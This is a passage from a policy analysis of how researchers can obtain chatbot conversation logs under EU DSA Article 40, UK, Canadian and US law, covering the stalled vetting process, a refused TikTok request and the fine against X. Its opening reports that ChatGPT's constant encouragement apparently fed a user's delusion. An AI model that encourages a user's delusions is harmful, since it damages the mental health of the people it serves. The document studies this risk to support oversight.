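It is more plausible that ChatGPT contributed to Allan Brooks's delusion, given the timing and the chatbot's constant encouragement. Brooks had no history of mental illness and broke free of the delusion after about three weeks, according to Fortune (2025). But Google's Gemini helped him recover, and researchers with access only to ChatGPT's logs would miss that conversation.

If a user stops writing, researchers can't tell from the log whether the person recovered, changed chatbots or died. Psychiatrists may know what happened to a patient but usually can't see the conversations. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, but the review didn't include an analysis of any transcripts.

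In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected both conversations and health measures from 102 adults in Australia who had used AI companions before. They built a companion service modelled on Character.AI. The participants chatted for a week, reported their mood three times a day and then spent a week without the service. The researchers collected 17,305 exchanges and measured depression at the start, after one week and after two weeks.

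Participants with few signs of depression, loneliness or anxiety at the start remained fairly stable. The others felt some relief while using the companions, but their moods fluctuated more and some became more depressed after they stopped. Every participant used the service, so the study can't show whether those people would have become more depressed anyway. For good ethical reasons, Deng and colleagues also excluded people with serious mental health conditions, who may be most at risk.

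The Ghent team couldn't link OpenAI's coded accounts to health records without knowing who the users were. It would need volunteers who agreed to share both their account data and their health records, along with similar people who used ChatGPT less or not at all. Some outcomes would still be too rare to study this way. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, roughly the EU average, researchers who followed 20,000 people for a year could expect two deaths. Changes in depression scores would be more practical to study.

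OpenAI could provide stronger causal evidence by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. The Ghent team could request the results and learn whether people with the safeguard were less likely to write about suicide again in the following weeks, although some might have taken the subject to another chatbot.

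## How vetted access has worked in its first year

The Ghent team needed a coordinator's approval to study these questions under Article 40. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications opened, no coordinator had approved any application.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, researchers should have been able to use the procedure from 17 February 2024 but had to wait another 20 months. The German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced the launch on 29 October 2025 in *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* and said it was well prepared to review applications.

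### Demand and decisions

Coordinators had reason to expect a rush of applications. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), and 103 of them planned to apply within a year of the opening. Because each service needs its own application, they expected to file 602 in total, or almost six each, including 448 in the first six months.

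*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after access opened. That is about a ninth of the number that 103 people had planned to submit in the first six months.

The survey was only a rough forecast. The regulator found respondents through research networks, asked them to pass the questionnaire on, and called the resulting figures indicative. Planning six applications also takes much less work than writing one. Only 16% of respondents had full funding for their plans, 58% named funding as a barrier, and 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. Some researchers may have waited to see what happened to the first applicants.

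Coimisiún na Meán's figures are also a poor measure of demand for chat logs. The Commission had not yet designated a chatbot, and only 3% of respondents gave serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being as their main subject, compared with 42% for elections, civic debate and public security. Most applications received by May 2026 were for social media data, although the risks they covered included AI features.

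Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in late February 2026. They predicted a slow process because researchers, coordinators, data protection officers and platforms would start with different vocabularies and expectations. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official confirmed in May that no researcher had yet obtained access. The official added that national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start.

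The next dated report, from 16 September, is *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to the notes, coordinators go through several rounds with applicants before they consider approval, and "None have been approved yet."

By then the normal limit of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications counted in May. Even one filed on 19 May would have been due for a decision around 10 September. Each of the 49 had therefore failed, been withdrawn or taken longer than normal.

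Nobody seems to have reported an approval, a reasoned request or a delivery of data between Weller's talk and early December 2026. A recent approval could have gone unreported, though the coordinator is supposed to publish an overview of each one on the Commission's portal. Refusals are harder to count. Matheson, whose note dates from after February 2026, knew of one in Ireland, probably the refusal that Goanta and Iamnitchi have described publicly.

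### The refused TikTok request

Goanta and Iamnitchi belonged to a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how money shapes political content on TikTok. They started with Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams seemed to have unfairly helped some candidates. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks that December, so the subject looked like a safe choice.

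Some of the data they requested was public but hard to collect through TikTok's unreliable research tools, such as posts with particular hashtags or from particular accounts. The rest was not public:

- records of people resharing TikTok content outside the platform;
- content that users had reported;
- internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's community standards.

The team planned to measure the risks from paid political content, examine how openly people disclosed the payments, and study how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules.

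Two of the applicants had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work in practice. The group applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal became available, which they give as 28 October 2025. The Irish regulator's refusal reached them on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

The application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator found that the researchers had not proved their affiliation and had given too little detail on their commercial independence, their security measures, their need for the data over the period requested, and what they would publish. It did not fault their disclosure of funding or the purpose of the research, so it apparently accepted that paid political content could be a systemic risk. Because it refused the application for lack of evidence, a team with the same question and better documents might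 succeed.

Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had misunderstood what they were applying for. A grant application is mostly a discussion among academics about whether an idea is good. Under Article 40, researchers ask a public authority to issue a legal demand that someone can challenge in court, so the authority needs evidence that would hold up there. This helps explain why the regulator would not accept untranslated documents, in Dutch or other languages, from people who clearly worked at Dutch universities.

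Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of the refusal, since they applied partly to test the rules and before coordinators had issued much guidance. That seems generous to the regulator. MLex reported the Irish guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the refusal. The regulator could also have used its power under the Broadcasting Act to demand more information. A request for translations would have fixed the simplest of the five failures, but they mention no such request. Coordinators may have become more willing to go back to applicants since then, judging by the several rounds that Weller described.

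The Ghent team could solve some of these problems easily with better paperwork, but security would be harder. Only 39% of the researchers in the Irish survey had access to a secure processing environment, and only a third expected to use one run by a platform or a third party. Many were planning studies of social media, where less protected access may be enough. To study conversations about self-harm, a team without such an environment would probably have to find a partner that had one or use OpenAI's.

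### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

An early request involving generative AI was for much less sensitive data. On the day the rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch applied to the German coordinator for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search, and how many stay on Google and read its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the links.

Vermeulen and Lemoine, in their commentary on ChatGPT's designation, treated this project as an example of vetted access already in use. But in its own announcements, AlgorithmWatch describes only a request. No coordinator had approved any application by mid-September 2026, so AlgorithmWatch can't have had Google's data under Article 40(4) when the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August. The outcome of its request does not appear to be public.

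Google could object that the requested counts are commercially sensitive, but only after a coordinator had approved the request. If a request like this can go more than ten months without approval, one for 20,000 conversations about self-harm is unlikely to be approved faster.

Google's AI Overviews had already changed by the time AlgorithmWatch applied. In tests in September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily got summaries about the German government, several of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. By late October, the summaries were appearing less often for political searches. AlgorithmWatch had joined a complaint to the German coordinator in the meantime, but it couldn't tell whether Google had made the change because of the complaint.

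AlgorithmWatch had also tried to study chatbots under Article 40 much earlier. On 17 February 2024, the day the procedure should have started, it requested data about their use before that June's European Parliament elections, but the procedure did not begin to work until 16 months after the vote.

### What the fine against X shows

After a coordinator approves a request, the company has to deliver the data, and the Commission has to act if it doesn't. Nobody has tested this for vetted access. The nearest evidence comes from requests for public data under Article 40(12).

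In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists three breaches: the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising repository, and the failure to give researchers public data. The details of the decision became known in January 2026, when a US House committee that had obtained it by subpoena published it. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of the fine to data access.

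In the first five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on requests part-time. X would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. It repeatedly took more than a month to reply, but gave researchers two weeks to do so. Anyone could buy equivalent data from X for $5,000 a month or more, so X can't have been refusing researchers mainly to protect its users.

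X seems to be an extreme case. It rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters of those it received, according to Bruns's notes on the tracking of such requests. But other companies have also read the law narrowly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes platforms refusing requests because the research would not contribute exclusively to the study of systemic risks in the EU. Approval doesn't guarantee complete data. Of the 27 researchers in the Irish survey who had applied through a platform's existing access programme, two received everything they had asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing.

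Vetted access removes some of these opportunities for obstruction, because a coordinator judges the applicants and specifies the data. OpenAI could not reject the Ghent team because of the country its members live in or the risk they study. The company could still deliver the data late, leave out part of the sample or document it poorly, and the team might need the Commission's help to get what was missing.

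The Commission can order fairly specific remedies. According to Marsh and Seiling, it told X to drop its restrictive conditions for researchers, provide free access without undue delay, let researchers request higher data limits, and stop using its contracts to ban independent collection of public posts. X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up an action plan. The Commission has also accepted commitments from AliExpress, so it can sometimes get a company to change without a fine.

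Enforcement is slow, though. The investigation of X took two years, including 17 months between the preliminary findings and the fine. If OpenAI withheld the Ghent data in September 2027 and the Commission took as long to act, the team would wait until September 2029 for a decision.

One part of the decision could help a chatbot study sooner. The Commission rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risks" and accepted that researchers may study how people use a service and what content it carries, as well as its design. It also accepted small and qualitative studies. Article 40(4) describes systemic risks in nearly the same words as Article 40(12), so the Ghent team could cite the decision if anyone objected that a close reading of a few hundred conversations was too small a study.

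### The load on Ireland's coordinator

Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its survey, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. It is now also responsible for ChatGPT. Respondents planned 448 applications for the first six months, and 317 of these concerned services based in Ireland, which would have meant about 12 a week. If Ireland received the same share of the 49 actual applications, it had received about 35 by May 2026.

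Even that number has apparently been hard to handle. Coimisiún na Meán has a dedicated team that includes academics, but Goanta and Iamnitchi describe national authorities as short of resources and warn that every badly prepared application lengthens the queue. The regulator also has other work under the DSA, including formal investigations of X, LinkedIn and TikTok. Each approval would add to its work because it must then monitor the researchers, as Matheson points out.

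Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's coordinator, prefers EU applicants to go to their home coordinators first, though this saves it only limited work. A home coordinator can check national matters, such as whether a body counts as a research organisation, but Coimisiún na Meán still has to make its own full assessment.

Applications for ChatGPT data would join this queue from January 2027. No coordinator appears to have settled whether Article 40 covers conversations without a web search, among other questions, so the first few applications could take far more work than another request for TikTok posts. A decision on one of them, whether approval or refusal, would make later applications easier to prepare.

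### When the data arrive after the model has changed

Delay particularly harms research on chatbots because companies replace their models often. The 77 model versions that Transluce tested came out in little more than two years, about three a month. While the first applicants waited for access, OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier risky conversations and launched a version for teenagers.

Suppose the Ghent team asked for conversations from November 2026 to January 2027. If the Irish regulator approved the application at the deadline and OpenAI used every stage of the procedure, the data could arrive in late September 2027. If the regulator refused in May and the team reapplied on 1 September, the second decision would be due shortly before Christmas. The data might then not arrive until April 2028, when the newest conversations would be almost 15 months old.

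Users would also have kept deleting chats during the wait. OpenAI has no reasoned request to follow until the coordinator approves the study, so a longer wait leaves a more selective sample. The team could ask for chats from the three months before delivery instead of fixed dates, if the coordinator allowed it. It would then get newer conversations but have to plan its comparison of model versions without knowing which versions OpenAI would be using.

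Old logs are still useful for some purposes. Researchers could check OpenAI's claim that substandard replies fell by 65% after its October 2025 update, provided the company still held enough conversations from before and after it. They could also study how delusions build up over months, as Moore and colleagues did with logs that came mostly from an older model. But vetted access is a poor way to discover a fault that is hurting people now. Within about two months of the launch of ChatGPT's teenage version, testers with invented accounts showed that its alerts to parents were failing.

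Researchers in other fields also wait a long time for sensitive data. *ReLEAF* (2026) cites access times of 8 to 15 months at three UK health-data providers. Ten and a half months would be within that range for a single application, but the health researchers did get their data. Delay also matters less for many medical questions, because diseases usually change more slowly than chatbots.

*ReLEAF* proposes a faster arrangement for routinely collected health data. The data holder knows who the researchers are but does not closely review their plans before giving them initial access. Sharing the full text of conversations about self-harm this way would remove one of the main protections. The arrangement might suit an in-house analysis in which researchers received only counts and the company's system blocked counts for small groups.

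Goanta and Iamnitchi defend the high burden of proof even though they failed to meet it. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. AlgorithmWatch objects that long and unpredictable waits make it hard for organisations to use the law at all. Both have a point, because the delays have different causes. If a regulator spends two months testing a university's plan to protect 20,000 private conversations, it may prevent a leak. But the TikTok team lost months to untranslated documents and missing guidance, and that delay did nothing to protect users.

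More staff, earlier guidance and prompt notice of missing documents would shorten the process without weakening any safeguard. Coordinators could also take less than the full 80 working days to review requests that seek only counts, like AlgorithmWatch's, and keep the longest reviews for requests that seek people's conversations. Until coordinators start approving applications, a team that needs results within a year would do better to begin with test accounts and donated chats, and apply for OpenAI's logs at the same time.

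## Laws that could extend vetted access to other chatbots

Article 40 covers only designated services, so faster decisions by coordinators would not help anyone study most companion apps. Legislators would have to amend EU law or write new rules elsewhere to give vetted researchers access to other chatbots. Canada's government has proposed the closest equivalent in a bill that explicitly covers chatbots.

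### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act covers some chatbots that Article 40 doesn't, because its duties for general-purpose models don't depend on how many people use an app. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which here means dangers from the most capable models, not the risks listed in the DSA. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the providers.

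A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it generally agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the models after release. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

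None of this entitles researchers to chat logs. Evaluators only get access to a model they can question. The code suggests that companies monitor their models after release, for example through privacy-preserving analysis of prompts and replies, but the companies would do this monitoring themselves.

Legislators could add a procedure like Article 40's to the AI Act, but they would have to decide which company should supply the conversations. If a small therapy app runs on an OpenAI model, the AI Act's duties for the model fall on OpenAI, but the company that runs the app may hold the only lasting copy of the chats.

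### The evaluation of the DSA

The European Commission has begun an evaluation that could lead to changes in the DSA itself. Its call for evidence opened on 4 December 2026 and closes on 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. The evaluation will examine which services the DSA covers and how the DSA interacts with other laws, so respondents could propose adding chatbots. The announcement does not mention chatbots or researchers' access to data.

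The call closes ten days before the Ghent team would apply, so no one will be able to report experience with vetted access to ChatGPT in time. The Commission also plans targeted consultations, which could collect some of that experience later.

An amendment naming chatbots in the DSA could settle whether Article 40 covers ChatGPT conversations that don't use web search. A companion app with two million users would still be too small to be covered unless legislators also lowered the size threshold. The European Commission reviewed that threshold in November 2025 because legislators had asked for an early check on whether it needed adjusting. A better amendment for safety research would let the Commission designate a smaller chatbot when there is evidence of serious harm.

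Any amendment would take years. The EU adopted the DSA 22 months after the Commission proposed it in December 2020. If the Commission proposed an amendment as soon as it finished the evaluation and legislators worked at the same speed, they would adopt it in about September 2029. Companies would then need time to prepare.

### The UK's unused power

The UK could act sooner because its government already has the power to require access. Section 154A of the Online Safety Act, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lets a minister make regulations requiring providers of regulated services to supply information for independent research into online safety. Ofcom, the regulator, could already demand information for its own supervision, but Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access* (2026) points out that those powers were not designed to give researchers systematic access.

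The regulations could resemble Article 40, with applications, "researcher access notices" to companies, safeguards, penalties and appeals, but most of these are optional. Section 154A defines independent research only as research not done on behalf of a regulated provider, so a commercial consultancy might qualify. Ministers would have to add Article 40's conditions on affiliation and commercial independence if they wanted them.

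Under section 154A, the regulations can't require a company to break data protection law, but the duty to supply the information is taken into account when deciding whether supplying it would break that law. A company could therefore rely on a legal duty instead of its users' consent, as in the EU.

Ministers have not used the power. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said on 30 March 2026 that the government had not yet published a consultation on the regulations (UK Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). Ministers must consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, companies and researchers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set of regulations. In September, Boutopoulou wrote in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that the government still had to decide how a new body to manage access would be run, funded and built.

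Boutopoulou was the lead author of a taskforce report that recommended such a body, called a data intermediary, as well as web scraping and data donation. An intermediary could fix a practical weakness of Article 40, since most researchers in the Irish survey had no secure processing environment of their own. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Comments on Ofcom’s Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), similarly suggested a secure environment run by the government. An intermediary should leave chat logs on the company's servers where it can, to avoid creating a second copy that thieves could target.

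Only some chatbots are regulated services. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content with each other, search more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. Services don't need 45 million users to be covered, so the power could reach a small chatbot that searches the web. It could also reach a companion app where users publish characters for others, though perhaps not users' private conversations with those characters. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

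According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, the government is expected to use new powers to amend the Online Safety Act and regulate AI-generated content more strictly. One of these powers concerns illegal AI-generated content, and ministers may be able to use it to make every chatbot a regulated service. Section 154A could then apply to them all. But a regime built around illegal content might leave out legal replies that are still harmful.

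Companies are likely to argue for narrow regulations. Project DisCo's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, from a blog run by a technology industry association, calls the range of "online safety matters" potentially very broad. In evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who helped shape the Act's approach, observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions. If Ofcom ran researcher access the same way, ministers would improve researchers' chances of getting chat logs by naming them in the regulations.

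### Canada's chatbot bill

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34*, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill defines a chatbot service as a publicly available AI system that holds human-like conversations and that people can use to simulate lasting relationships, including friendship, intimacy and therapy (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). This definition fits companion apps much better than the DSA's definitions do. ChatGPT probably fits too, because some people use it that way.

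Officials said the law would apply to services with enough users in Canada, but that the government could also regulate smaller services linked to harmful behaviour, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa introduces bill to ban social media for kids under 16*. Article 40 has no such exception for smaller services.

Under Canada's Bill C-34, a new Digital Safety Commission would accredit researchers and could order companies to give them electronic data. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) reports that the commission could set conditions on confidentiality, data security, intellectual property and personal information. The bill deals with accreditation and access orders in separate sections. If accreditation lasted beyond one project, researchers would not have to prove their affiliation with every request, which Article 40 requires.

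The research must relate to the law's purposes. According to BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, one purpose is to let Canadians benefit from chatbots while reducing the risk of harm. The team in Toronto would therefore not have to argue that private replies amount to a systemic risk. For example, it could study the proposed duty to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available.

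However, the team might not get the conversations. The bill requires social media companies to list the electronic data they used to prepare their safety plans, but the list leaves out content "communicated by users". If the same exception applied to chatbots, and researchers could order only what was on the list, they couldn't get the prompts. They might still get the replies, since the chatbot wrote those. This would be a poor compromise, because replies often repeat what the user said, and researchers need the prompts to judge whether the replies were dangerous.

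The bill had reached second reading by the summer, but members had not begun debating it at that stage, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). DLA Piper expects the changes to take several years even if Parliament moves quickly, because the government must still write most of the details into regulations. A similar bill from 2024 never passed.

### Proposals in the United States

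The best-known American proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, predates ChatGPT. Senators released a draft in December 2021 and introduced versions in 2022 and 2023. Boutopoulou reports that it has since returned to the Senate. In the earlier versions, researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal funding agency. If the foundation approved a project, large platforms would have to supply the data under privacy and security rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

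That procedure is close to Article 40's, but the earlier versions covered services where people mainly interact with content from other users, which leaves out private chats with an AI model. Congress could add chatbots to the definition of covered services and keep much of the rest.

Newer chatbot bills mostly take other approaches. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) identifies six themes in the bills introduced that year: transparency, age checks and access for minors, content safety, professional services, data protection, and liability. Researcher access is not one of them, though a single bill could still include it. King asked Congress for vetted access in November 2025, but no federal or state chatbot law appears to provide it.

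Independent audits are the nearest substitute for vetted access. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119, a 2026 bill to protect children who use companion chatbots, describes annual independent audits of operators, as well as reports by the state's attorney general. An auditor could examine chat logs to see whether a company had followed the law. That might catch a broken safeguard, but researchers couldn't use the audit to study questions that lawmakers hadn't anticipated.

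### How the four access schemes compare

The table leaves out the AI Act and California's audits, because neither lets researchers apply for data. The American column describes the earlier versions of the federal bill.

| | EU: Article 40 | UK: section 154A | Canada: Bill C-34 | US: platform bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves researchers | National coordinator | Ofcom or another body, if regulations say so | Digital Safety Commission | National Science Foundation |
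| Purposes that count | Systemic risks in the EU and measures against them | Online safety matters | Purposes of the law, including safer chatbot use | Research on large platforms |
| Chatbots covered | ChatGPT, and those inside other designated services | Those with search, sharing between users or pornography | Large ones, and smaller ones that the government adds | Probably none that only talk to their user |
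| Protection for users | GDPR, vetting and safeguards set for each request | Data protection law; other safeguards left to regulations | Conditions on confidentiality, security and personal data | Privacy and security rules from the FTC |
| If a company refuses | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Penalties that regulations may create | Probably a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Action by the FTC |

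Canada's bill has the best coverage for chatbot research, and Article 40 has the most detailed safeguards. Canadian legislators could combine the two by adopting the EU's rules on necessity and secure environments. They could also make clear that researchers can request both prompts and replies. The UK government could write similar rules without a new act of Parliament, at least for the chatbots it already regulates.

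### What Article 40 borrows from other EU law

A country that copied only the text of Article 40 would get a much weaker system, because the article relies on the GDPR, the authorities that enforce it and the Commission's power to fine companies. The coordinators who vet researchers have other work under the DSA, so the EU didn't have to create 27 new authorities for vetting alone. The EU is also too large a market for most companies to leave.

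The UK already has a data protection law similar to the EU's and an online safety regulator. Canada has privacy laws but would have to set up its Digital Safety Commission. The United States would need the most new legislation because it has no general federal privacy law. Congress would need to specify how long researchers could keep chat logs, whether users could object, and who would pay if the logs leaked. It might also need to add an exception to the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts some online companies from disclosing the content of users' communications.

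The United States already has some arrangements that such a law could draw on. Approved researchers analyse confidential government records in its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, the model for the NYU centre's proposal, and can go to prison for disclosing those records. Federal health agencies issue certificates of confidentiality, which protect identifiable research data from most court demands. A similar rule could protect chat logs held by a university from legal demands, a protection that Article 40 does not provide.

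Smaller countries would find it harder to force a foreign AI company to comply, and may have too few applications to justify a specialist vetting team. They could accept another country's checks on a researcher's affiliation and security, but decide for themselves whether a project needs their residents' conversations. Several could also share one regulator and secure environment, which would give them more influence over the company.
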